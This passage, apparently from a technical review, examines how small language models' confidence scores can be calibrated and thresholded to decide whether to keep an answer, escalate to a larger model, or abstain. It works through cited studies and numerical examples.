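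When the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence figure together, the same measure fell to −0.63 in one layer. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect. If the reversal carried through to the output, wrong answers would tend to get higher confidence figures than right ones. Cacioli's seven models also gave both in one response, and all had AUROCs slightly above 0.5. They were instruction-tuned, unlike the Qwen model Miao and Ungar measured, but their results suggest that in practice the combined prompt produces a weak signal rather than a reversed one.

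Miao and Ungar could also change a model's stated confidence by steering its activations. The stated confidence of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 88%. Adding the confidence direction to the model's activations raised the average to 96%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 11%. Their final method estimates accuracy with a probe and then steers the stated confidence to match, which they report improves calibration by a factor of four to seven. A router can use the probe's estimate directly, so it doesn't need the steering.

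Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B computes its stated confidence while finishing the answer, before any request for a rating. They copied the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Activations at this position also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token log-probabilities did not.

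The extra information in stated confidence may have little to do with correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models first answered and stated their confidence, then chose whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". For four models without reasoning, the smallest with 27 billion parameters, stated confidence usually predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When the analysis combined stated confidence with token probabilities to predict correctness, typically only 2% of the explained variation was unique to stated confidence. A router that already has token probabilities would therefore gain little by also asking the model for its confidence, at least with models like these.

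### Seeing its own answer, and seeing advice

Asking for confidence after the answer has another drawback, because the model can see what it wrote. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then chose again with its first choice either visible or hidden. In some cases the prompt also gave advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. The researchers read confidence from the probabilities of the two options, so their results concern the model's internal confidence, not a figure it wrote.

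Without advice, the model should be as confident the second time it is asked as it was the first. The average difference was 0.001 when its earlier choice was hidden. When that choice was visible, its second confidence was 0.21 too high, and it never changed its choice.

Advice that contradicted the model had the opposite effect. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its choice, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

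(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its choice. With the first choice hidden, the model's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a drop of that size would take it to about 0.37, and the model would switch. Advice that agreed with the model moved its confidence by only about 1.1 times the correct amount.

P(True) and confidence requested after the answer both show the model its own answer, so the kind of overconfidence Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found could affect them. It may also make answers harder to rank by confidence, because doubtful answers have more room to rise than those near 100%. The model can still correct a wrong answer it is shown. When the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one on a trivial task, picking the even number from a pair, it corrected the mistake in about three quarters of cases.

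The overreaction to contrary advice matters more for routers that put retrieved text or another model's answer in the prompt. A wrong passage could lower the small model's confidence in a correct answer, and the program would then escalate the query unnecessarily.

### Better results from commercial models

Stated confidence can work well in a cascade. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested it at Khan Academy, an online education provider. The models read a student's conversation with a chatbot about a math problem and judged whether the student had met a specific criterion. Burleigh compared 2,100 of these judgments with the majority view of three expert raters.

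The small models were GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which run on their providers' servers. They are cheap, but Burleigh describes models of 1 to 8 billion parameters as well below them. In a single response, each model gave its judgment, then a justification, then the probability from 0 to 100 that the judgment was correct.

Agreement with the raters is given as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

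| Small model | AUROC of stated confidence | Different figures used | Kappa, small model | Kappa, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 13 | 0.783 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.757 | 36 | 0.677 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 3 | 0.740 | 0.810 |

Claude Haiku's AUROC is higher than any that Nguyen found for log-probability. The model's average confidence was also lower when one of the three human raters dissented (0.83) than when all three agreed (0.91). This is some evidence that its confidence reflects real ambiguity in the student's work.

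The best cascade, which passed Haiku's less confident judgments to Claude Opus 4.6, reached a kappa of 0.802 at 76% lower cost and 61% lower latency than Opus alone. At 24% of the cost of Opus, it can have escalated at most about 24% of judgments, assuming the escalated ones were of average cost. Random routing would need to escalate roughly half of all judgments to reach the same kappa, so Haiku's stated confidence helped identify which ones to escalate.

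But the gain in agreement was small. Haiku alone had a kappa of 0.783, with a margin of error up to 0.813, and Burleigh chose the threshold and measured the result on the same judgments. Gemini Flash-Lite stated nearly the same confidence every time, and no threshold closed its gap with the large model.

These results are compatible with Cacioli's because the conditions differed. Burleigh's models are newer and larger, and they judged students' work against written criteria instead of recalling facts. They also wrote a justification before stating their confidence, which Cacioli's prompt did not request. Burleigh did not vary these conditions separately, so it is unclear which of them helped. But size and prompt are not enough, since Flash-Lite had the same prompt as Haiku and still gave only three different confidence figures.

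Stated confidence varies just as much among the leading models and their cheaper versions. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private four-option questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models could not have known. Each model gave its answer and its confidence together.

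Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the ranking doesn't only measure how well models judge their own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of questions. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, even though its confidence would have been the same for right and wrong answers. A model that was right half the time and always stated 50% would be just as well calibrated but would get a worse score of 0.25.

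Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Low accuracy alone cannot explain this, because always stating 50% would have scored 0.25 at any accuracy. Most of its stated confidence levels were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions. It also scored worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, so replacing a small model with a newer one can make stated confidence less reliable.

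## What does calibration on labelled data add, and can a threshold be set without it?

A confidence score can route queries only after someone chooses a threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't determine what that threshold should be. Whether choosing it requires labelled answers depends on what the threshold is meant to control.

### Limiting cost and limiting errors

An owner whose budget allows escalating 30% of questions can set the threshold without labels. The program records the small model's confidence scores on 1,000 recent questions, sorts them and uses the 300th lowest as the threshold. It should then escalate about 27% to 33% of similar future questions, and a larger sample would narrow that range.

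An owner who wants at most 5% of the retained answers to be wrong can't find the threshold from the scores alone. Two services could record the same scores, yet 95% of the answers scoring above 0.8 might be right in one and only 70% in the other.

Dou, Lian and Li (2026) also argue in *Conformal Cascade* that, for cascades in general, no formula converts a target error rate into a threshold on a raw confidence score. A cascade's owner therefore has to search for a threshold on labelled questions, and search again for each new pair of models or kind of question. The paper contrasts its method, which needs labels to limit errors, with the earlier C3PO, which calibrates without labels and limits the chance of exceeding a cost budget.

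### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Calibration on labelled data converts a raw score into an estimated probability that the model's answer is correct. The two most common methods start from the logit of the score c, which is log(c / (1 − c)). The logit is 0 when c is 0.5, positive above that and negative below it.

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a number T and converts the result back:

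ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20. Dividing by T = 2 gives 1.10, which converts back to a calibrated score of 0.75. Values of T above 1 move every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, while values below 1 move scores away from 0.5. This T acts on the finished score and is separate from the temperature used to sample tokens.

Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a slope a and adds a constant b:

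ĉ = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = −1.5, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.40. To find a and b, a program takes answers that someone has graded, sets y to 1 for right ones and 0 for wrong ones, and picks the values that minimise

−Σ [y log ĉ + (1 − y) log(1 − ĉ)]

This sum is large when the calibrated score is very high for a wrong answer or very low for a correct one. Calibration fits only two numbers, so a few hundred graded answers can be enough, far fewer than a trained router with hundreds of weights may need.

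The constant b matters a great deal for small models. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to state their confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Gemma3-1B stated very high confidence but was right on only 25.5% of grade-school science questions from the ARC-Challenge test. Expected calibration error sorts answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. For Gemma3-1B, it was 0.687 for the raw figures, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling, which also fits b.

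Temperature scaling fails here because it can't move a score across 0.5. If every raw score is above 0.5 and the model is right less than half the time, the calibration error must exceed 0.5 minus the accuracy, which is 0.245 for this model. Eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and test came within about one percentage point of this limit.

Gemma3-1B's confidence had an AUROC of 0.516, close to chance, so Platt scaling mostly gave every answer a score near 25%. The 0.030 therefore does not make the model's confidence useful.

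Shen also tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the labelled answers instead of a smooth curve. Its calibration error was about as low as with Platt scaling, but it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20 to about five, which gives a router fewer thresholds to choose from.

### When calibration changes which questions a router escalates

Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps one model's scores in the same order, so escalating the least confident 30% of questions selects the same ones before and after calibration. Shen proves that this scaling also preserves every available trade-off between the share of answers retained and their error rate.

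However, temperature scaling can change which questions rank as more confident when it works on all the answer options together. If a model gives the four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 on one question and 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 on another, the first question has the higher top score. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The top scores become 0.39 and 0.44, so the second question now ranks higher.

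Calibration can also change the routing when a program compares the confidence of two models. Suppose the small model's raw score is 0.90 on question A and 0.60 on question B, while the large model's scores are 0.95 and 0.70. The large model's lead is 0.05 on A and 0.10 on B, so the program should escalate B first. If the small model is overconfident and needs a temperature of T = 2, its scores fall to 0.75 and 0.55. The large model's lead is then 0.20 on A and 0.15 on B, so the program should escalate A first.

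Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, built a cascade on this comparison, with Llama 8B as the small model and Llama 70B as the large one. They calibrated both models on labelled questions and sorted those questions into bands by the small model's confidence. In each band, they subtracted the small model's average calibrated confidence from the large model's. The cascade keeps the small model's answer in the bands where this difference is smallest and sends the remaining questions to the large model. Routing a new question requires only the small model's score, which determines its band.

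They scored the cascade by the average share of the performance gap between the two models that it closed, much as Ong and colleagues scored RouteLLM, so random routing again scores 0.5. The table compares the calibrated cascade with the matrix-factorization version of RouteLLM, a trained router, using whichever of three training set-ups did best.

| Test | Calibrated cascade | Trained router |
|---|---|---|
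| MMLU | 0.701 | 0.550 |
| GSM8K | 0.750 | 0.623 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.690 | 0.591 |

If the large model is 15 points more accurate than the small one, a score of 0.70 means an average gain of 3 points over random routing. The choice of calibration method hardly changed the score. On MMLU, temperature and Platt scaling both scored 0.701, and on the other two tests they differed by about 0.01.

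Hao and colleagues report that calibrated confidence also routed better than raw confidence on all five of their language tests, though they plot this comparison without giving numbers. On MMLU, calibration cut the small model's calibration error on new questions from 0.183 to 0.090. They call the method training-free, but it uses half of each validation set as labelled examples, and they don't say how many questions that was.

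The experiment omits the simplest alternative, a threshold on Llama 8B's raw score alone. If the large model's lead shrinks steadily as the small model becomes more confident, the cascade lets the small model answer queries in its most confident bands, as a plain threshold would. Claude's lead in Nguyen's results roughly followed this pattern, so the two rules would have made similar choices there. Hao and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a program should calibrate two models before comparing them, but not that calibration improves on a single model's raw score.

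### A threshold based on prices

An owner can also use calibrated probabilities to calculate a threshold from the value of a right answer and the price of a cloud call. Suppose a right answer is worth 5 cents, a wrong one is worth nothing, a cloud call costs 1 cent and the cloud model is right 79% of the time. If the small model's answer has a probability p of being right, keeping it is worth 5p cents on average. Escalating is worth 5 × 0.79 − 1, or 2.95 cents. The program should therefore escalate when p is below 2.95 / 5, which is 0.59.

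The general form, with A for the cloud model's accuracy, is

escalate if p < A − (cost of a call) / (value of a right answer)

The threshold does not include the cost of running the small model because that money has already been spent. If the call cost 2 cents, the threshold would fall to 0.39. If instead a wrong answer did 5 cents of harm, the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer would be 10 cents, and the threshold would rise to 0.69.

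This rule comes from Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer, as *Language Model Cascades* (2024) notes. In Chow's version, declining has a fixed penalty, and the classifier should decline whenever its chance of error exceeds that penalty. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) derives the same rule for a small model that defers to a large one. In the example, the penalty for escalating is 0.41, the sum of the cloud model's 0.21 chance of error and the call's cost of 0.20 relative to a right answer.

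The penalty is fixed only if the cloud model is equally accurate on every question. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the best rule is to escalate when the cloud model's chance of answering correctly exceeds the small model's by more than the relative cost of the call. If the cloud model's accuracy is constant, this rule is the same as a threshold on the small model's confidence, but that accuracy usually varies. If the small model has a 35% chance on a question and the cloud model only 50%, escalation adds 0.75 cents of value and costs 1 cent. The program should therefore keep the small model's answer, even though 0.35 is well below the threshold of 0.59.

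Questions with unreliable answer keys cause a similar problem. Jitkrittum and colleagues consider questions whose labels may be random, so neither model can do better than chance. The small model is unlikely to be right on these questions, so a confidence threshold tends to escalate them to the larger model, which does no better.

The rule also requires p to be a real probability, which Nguyen's hand-scaled log-probability score is not. A threshold of 0.59 on that score would keep any answer whose tokens had a geometric mean probability above 27%. On the exam questions, the router would probably keep many answers with much less than a 59% chance of being right.

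*UCCI* (2026) fits this conversion with isotonic regression. It proves that, among rules that use only the small model's uncertainty, a threshold on the result achieves a required accuracy at the lowest cost. The proof assumes that the benefit of escalation per dollar never falls as the small model's chance of error rises. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labelled examples, so halving it could take eight times as many labels.

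### How many labels a guarantee needs

To keep the error rate below a limit, a system's owner could try several thresholds on graded answers and pick one that meets the limit. But the error rate in a small sample can be lower than the long-run rate. If 10% of a model's retained answers are wrong in the long run, a sample of 20 retained answers contains no errors 12% of the time.

Shen therefore uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the sample. If k of n retained answers are wrong, the bound is the error rate U at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is δ. Shen sets δ to 5%, so the bound is too low at most one time in 20. With no errors in the sample, it is the solution of

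(1 − U)^n = δ

Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so Shen divides δ by the number of thresholds tested. The table shows how many retained answers the owner must grade without finding an error to certify each limit.

| Limit on errors among retained answers | One threshold fixed in advance | Best of 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 27 |
| 10% | 29 | 57 |
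| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |

These are minimum figures. A router that keeps half of its questions needs twice as many labelled questions to get that many retained answers, and every error in the sample raises the number needed further.

The correction for testing several thresholds is necessary. An earlier method picks the loosest threshold that passes its check on the calibration data. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an exact counterexample in which this method's error rate on new questions exceeds the target. The error rate can exceed the target by the most when a router keeps few answers. If an average error bound is off by one wrong answer per 100 questions and the router keeps only 10 of those 100 answers, the error rate among the 10 could be 10 points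 over the target.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes another way to correct for testing multiple thresholds, called Learn-Then-Test, which treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. One version tests the thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't have to divide δ among them.

### What Shen could certify

Shen ran the eleven models, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, on one laptop and tested them on ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For each model and test, Shen used 200 labelled questions to fit Platt scaling and choose a threshold, then measured the result on 1,271 ARC-Challenge or 617 TruthfulQA questions. When a model's confidence fell below the threshold, the program passed the question to a person rather than to a larger model.

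In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started with, the right answer was always the first option, so always choosing A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before running any model. Anyone who calibrates on such a test without checking the order of the answers could judge a model reliable because it tends to pick A.

With a 20% limit on errors, only three of the 22 combinations received a certified threshold.

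| Model and test | Errors over all questions | Share of questions retained | Errors among retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the two ARC cases, the models were accurate enough to meet the limit with almost no filtering, so the confidence score contributed little to their certification. The score brought a model under the limit only on TruthfulQA, where that model answered fewer than half of the questions itself. No model had an AUROC above 0.66, and those below 2 billion parameters were close to 0.5. Shen tested only stated confidence. Log-probability usually ranks answers better, and the same procedure could certify more models with it.

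Shen could not certify anything at a 10% error limit, not even Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, which got only about 8% of questions wrong. The likely reason is that there were too few labels. If the program chooses among 20 thresholds and keeps all 200 answers, at most 8 can be wrong for it to certify the limit, but a model with an 8% error rate would get about 16 wrong on average. It would take roughly 2,000 labelled questions to show reliably that an 8% error rate is below 10%.

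A model without a certificate is therefore not necessarily unsafe. Gemma3-12B made errors on 10.8% of the ARC test questions, just over half the 20% limit, but received no certificate either. Under the same assumptions, it could have made about 24 errors on the 200 calibration questions and still passed. At its test error rate, we would expect about 22, so a slightly unlucky sample would be enough to fail it. More labels would not help the weakest models. If a model gets three quarters of its answers wrong and its confidence doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, no useful threshold can meet the limit.

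### Errors per retained answer and errors per question

Owners also need to check which error rate a guarantee covers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a model that keeps 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong. Its error rate is 20% among the answers it keeps but 2% over all questions. A router that keeps one question in ten can meet a 5% limit on errors over all questions even if half of the answers it keeps are wrong.

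Sun and colleagues limit errors as a share of all questions because these shares add up across the stages of a cascade, so each model can be given its own part of the limit. Their main comparison allows 45% of all questions to end in an accepted wrong answer, so it is weak evidence about the limits a real service would choose.

Dou and colleagues also control errors over all questions. Their program samples 16 answers and gives each option a score of 1 minus its share of the samples. It then discards options whose score is above a cutoff learned from labelled questions. If exactly one option remains, the program returns it. Otherwise, it escalates the question.

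In their example, A appears 10 times, B 4 times, and C and D once each, which gives scores of 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. With a cutoff of 0.5, only A remains, so the system keeps the small model's answer. With a cutoff of 0.8, both A and B remain, so the question goes to the large model.

The program sets the cutoff so that at least a share 1 − α of correct answers stay in the set. With two models, accepted errors make up at most 2α of all questions, so a 5% limit requires α = 2.5% and at least 39 labelled questions. Shen's method needs more labelled questions for a 5% limit, partly because its guarantee is stronger. The program also requires 16 answers from the small model to every question.

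### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. To test what happens when they don't, Shen chose a threshold for each of five models on ARC, with a 20% limit on errors, and applied it to TruthfulQA. The last two columns show the results when Shen first fitted a separate temperature for each test, which requires labels from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Retained, raw | Errors, raw | Retained, calibrated | Errors, calibrated |
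|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | No answers |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

Every raw threshold exceeded the limit. Calibration on the new test nearly brought Gemma3-12B's threshold within it, as the model's confidence ranked answers somewhat better than chance there (AUROC 0.640). Calibration didn't help Llama-3.1-8B, whose AUROC was 0.519. Shen also found that one temperature per test, shared by all models, gave an average calibration error of 0.155, hardly better than the 0.157 from a single temperature for everything. Using a separate temperature for each combination of model and test gave an error of 0.072.

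Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about transferring thresholds. They tested eight confidence methods on eight small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 14 datasets and two larger models to escalate to. Confidence matched correctness best with perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as mean log-probability, and with two probes that used the small model's activations. One probe was trained on the dataset it was tested on and the other on the remaining 13. Stated confidence was consistently among the worst methods, while P(True) worked well on some combinations of model and dataset and failed on others.

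The high ranking of perplexity supports Nguyen's view that the zero-shot signal can compete with trained estimators. The trained estimator here is of a stronger kind than a regression on question embeddings. Chuang and colleagues present most of these results as charts, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

*Confident or Seek Stronger* found that, for each model and method, the distribution of scores had nearly the same shape on all 14 datasets. The paper uses this similarity to set thresholds for a new dataset without any of its questions. A program sorts the scores from the other 13 datasets into 30 bands, samples 10% of each band, and finds the threshold that would escalate the desired share of the sample. On the held-out dataset, these thresholds gave nearly the same accuracy at each escalation rate as thresholds set from that dataset itself. With perplexity, choosing the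 threshold requires no labels. The paper's later NeurIPS version extends the tests to more than 5,000 settings and again finds that the scores depend little on the dataset.

These results are compatible with Shen's because Chuang and colleagues transferred an escalation rate, while Shen transferred an error limit. If a model's scores have the same distribution on easy and hard questions, a threshold will escalate the same share of both. But the average score will also be the same, so it can't match the model's accuracy on each. Shen's models are an extreme case, with a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 on every test and accuracy ranging from 22% to 92%.

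Even the escalation rate doesn't always transfer. Hossen and colleagues found gaps between languages that led them to try equal quotas. Changing the model is riskier than changing the questions. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) used one entropy threshold for three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters but needed different values for a 32-billion-parameter model and for models that write long answers. It recommends re-estimating the threshold from a small sample for each new model.

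An owner can watch the escalation rate for signs that the questions have changed, but a stable rate is weak evidence that accuracy hasn't fallen. When Shen moved Llama-3.1-8B from ARC to TruthfulQA, its accuracy fell from 76% to 51%, yet the threshold set on ARC still escalated only about 4% of questions. Detecting the extra errors would have required grading some of the answers the program kept.

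## Does a small model know when to escalate and when to abstain?

A threshold on the small model's confidence determines which answers a program keeps, but not whether it should escalate the other questions to the large model or abstain. The better choice depends on whether the large model would answer correctly, and the small model's confidence is only indirect evidence of that.

### Questions that neither model can answer

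The program should keep the small model's answer if it is correct, escalate if only the large model can answer correctly, and abstain if neither can. Low confidence from the small model suggests one of the last two cases but doesn't show which.

Pishehvar and colleagues found this problem on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about little-known subjects. In a small trial, Gemma-3 1B got 12% of the questions right and Gemma-3 12B got 28%. Both models were wrong on the same 72%, so escalating every error would have corrected fewer than one in five of them. Pishehvar and colleagues conclude that escalation is the wrong remedy when neither model has learned the facts. Their percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests a trial of only 25 questions. With so few, the true share that neither model can answer could be from about 50% to 88%.

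A grading error at first made both models look even worse. The grading program searched only the last sentence of each response for the right answer, so it marked a response wrong if the answer came earlier. Fixing this raised the large model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28% and the small model's from 4% to 12%. Anyone measuring how often both models fail should rule out such errors first, because they make abstention look like the right choice too often.

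When neither the small model nor the larger one has the facts, retrieving them can work better than calling the larger model. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of answering with and without retrieved text, retrieval raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 17.1% to 64.4%. But the model's correct abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose only from 23% to 35%, so it still needs a good abstention rule.

The GSM8K results suggest that confidence poorly separates fixable errors from those that neither model can avoid. If semantic entropy distinguishes both kinds of error from right answers equally well, the AUROCs that Pishehvar and colleagues report imply that it distinguishes the two kinds from each other with an AUROC of about 0.6. The implied AUROC was about 0.5 when they sampled new answers to the same problems. In the first run, the fixable errors tended to have higher entropy, so a rule that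 abstains when entropy is highest would have abstained on some of the questions most worth escalating.

### Choosing between an answer, escalation and abstention

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, abstaining scores 0, and escalating deducts 0.2. If the small model has probability p of being right, keeping its answer has an expected score of p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. If the large model has probability q of being right, escalating has an expected score of 5q − 4.2.

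| Small model right | Large model right | Value of keeping | Value of escalating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | +0.75 | +0.65 | Keep |
| 60% | 90% | −1.0 | +0.3 | Escalate |
| 60% | 50% | −1.0 | −1.7 | Abstain |

Keeping the answer beats abstaining only if p is above 0.8, and escalating beats abstaining only if q is above 0.84. The two-way cost rule from the previous section compares only keeping with escalating, so with p at 0.6 and q at 0.65 it would escalate, although escalating is worth −0.95 and abstaining is worth 0.

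A program that has only the small model's confidence can't distinguish the questions in the last two rows. If the two kinds are equally common, escalating all of them scores an average of −0.7 points per question, so the program should abstain on both. It then misses the 0.3 points per question it could have gained by escalating half of them.

The large model can also abstain, which makes escalation more valuable. If it answers 50% of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest, escalating is worth 0.5 − 0.2, or +0.3, instead of −1.7. No real model abstains that accurately, but the example shows that the value of escalating depends on the large model's confidence signal as well as its accuracy.

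*CATWAY* (2026) explains that three-way decision theory derives the thresholds for accepting, deferring and rejecting a case from losses like these. In the simplest version, the program applies two thresholds to the small model's confidence. It keeps answers with high scores, escalates those with middling scores and abstains on the rest. This works only if the large model would also get the questions with the lowest scores wrong.

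### Abstaining before the large model runs

*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) compared this two-threshold rule with cascades in which only the large model could abstain. It tested 16 pairs of models, mostly from the Llama family with 1 to 405 billion parameters. For each pair, about 300 labelled examples were used to set the thresholds and about 1,000 others to measure the results.

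They chose the thresholds to minimise

P(wrong answer) + λ_c × average cost + λ_a × P(abstention)

where λ_c and λ_a represent how much the owner dislikes cost and abstention compared with errors. They averaged the results over a range of values for both. The table shows what changed when the small model could abstain too.

| Test | Errors | Cost | Extra abstentions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −6.8% | −4.1% | 3.7 |
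| MedMCQA (medical exams) | −1.6% | −11.1% | 2.2 |
| MMLU | −3.2% | −15.2% | 3.0 |
| TriviaQA | −1.4% | −7.5% | 2.0 |
| TruthfulQA | −2.4% | −19.7% | 2.5 |
| XSum (summaries) | −14.6% | −20.3% | 11.0 |
| Average | −5.0% | −13.0% | 4.1 |

The combined loss fell by 2.2% on average but rose by 2.0% on TriviaQA. The benefit was greatest for owners who care about cost and don't much mind abstention.

The 5% reduction in errors is relative. The share of questions answered wrongly fell only from 13.7% to 13.0%, and declining another 4.1% of questions at random would have removed almost as many errors, about 0.6 points. On the medical questions, errors fell by 0.3 points, less than random abstention would have achieved, and the cascades still answered 19.4% of the questions wrongly. The lower cost is the stronger result, and it supports the idea that a small model can anticipate some of the large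 model's abstentions, which avoids running the large model on those questions.

The method isn't zero-shot, because Zellinger and colleagues used labelled examples to calibrate the confidence scores as well as to set the thresholds.

### When the prompt offers abstention

A program could instead explain the stakes to the small model and let it decide whether to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The prompt stated a threshold t, and the model was supposed to answer only if its chance of being right was above t. This rule is equivalent to a penalty of t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.75 therefore means a penalty of 3, and the penalty of 4 in the earlier example corresponds to t = 0.8.

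At t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than a program that always abstains, losing between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question. The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the size of the penalty did. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have increased abstention, but it barely changed the rate with that line in the prompt (−0.8 percentage points) and lowered it by 5.5 percentage points without it.

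In another test, Moon put the probability that the answer was right into the prompt, and the models still mostly ignored the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following it exactly and 0 means ignoring it, so not knowing their own accuracy is not the only reason they failed. Larger models can also be sensitive to wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B rarely abstained when given a prompt that worked for GPT-4o, but did abstain when given many paraphrases of that prompt.

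Moon's results favour applying the threshold outside the model. A program that used P(True), recalibrated on labelled answers, answered fewer questions as t rose, as it should, going from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At t = 0.5 it clearly scored better than the "I abstain" prompt, but at 0.75 the difference was within the margin of error. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, it answered 29% of questions and scored worse than always abstaining.

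Changes in a small model's answers can also reveal uncertainty that the model doesn't state. *Second Guess* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on each multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" as an option the second time. The models rarely chose it. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen changed 21 of its wrong answers to another of the original options and only 2 to "I don't know". The method kept an answer only if the model gave it both times.

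Abstaining cut wrong answers from 40% to 20% of all questions. The reported averages imply that the program abstained on 29% of questions and that about two thirds of the answers it discarded were wrong. Random abstention at the same rate would have left 28% of all questions with a wrong answer, so the signal is useful, but nearly three in ten of the answers the program kept were still wrong.

Aravindan and Kejriwal report a much smaller improvement for a threshold on token entropy, but that threshold discarded only about 13% of answers. About 64% of the discarded answers were wrong, compared with 68% for the two-prompt method, so the methods are closer than they appear from the headline figures. The extra option may also be unnecessary, because adding it changes the order of the options and they did not test reordering alone.

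### Training a model to decline

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and declining never earns anything. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, instead gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a fallback, which could mean abstaining or handing the task to another model. Standard training with this reward could collapse into a model that always declined. They therefore maximised

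(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

for each problem. The first term falls without limit as success becomes impossible, which gives the model a strong reason not to decline everything.

They trained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics. On AIME, the most cautious setting, c = 0.8, reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points. This is good evidence that training can teach a small model to decline many problems it would get wrong.

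The trained model may still not be cautious enough for high-stakes use. The reported figures imply a success rate of at most 17.8%, so at least a third of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 4 points per error, it would lose at least 18 points per 100 problems, whereas always abstaining would lose none. The training also didn't teach the model to recognize whether a larger model could solve the problems it declined.

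### Questions with no definite answer

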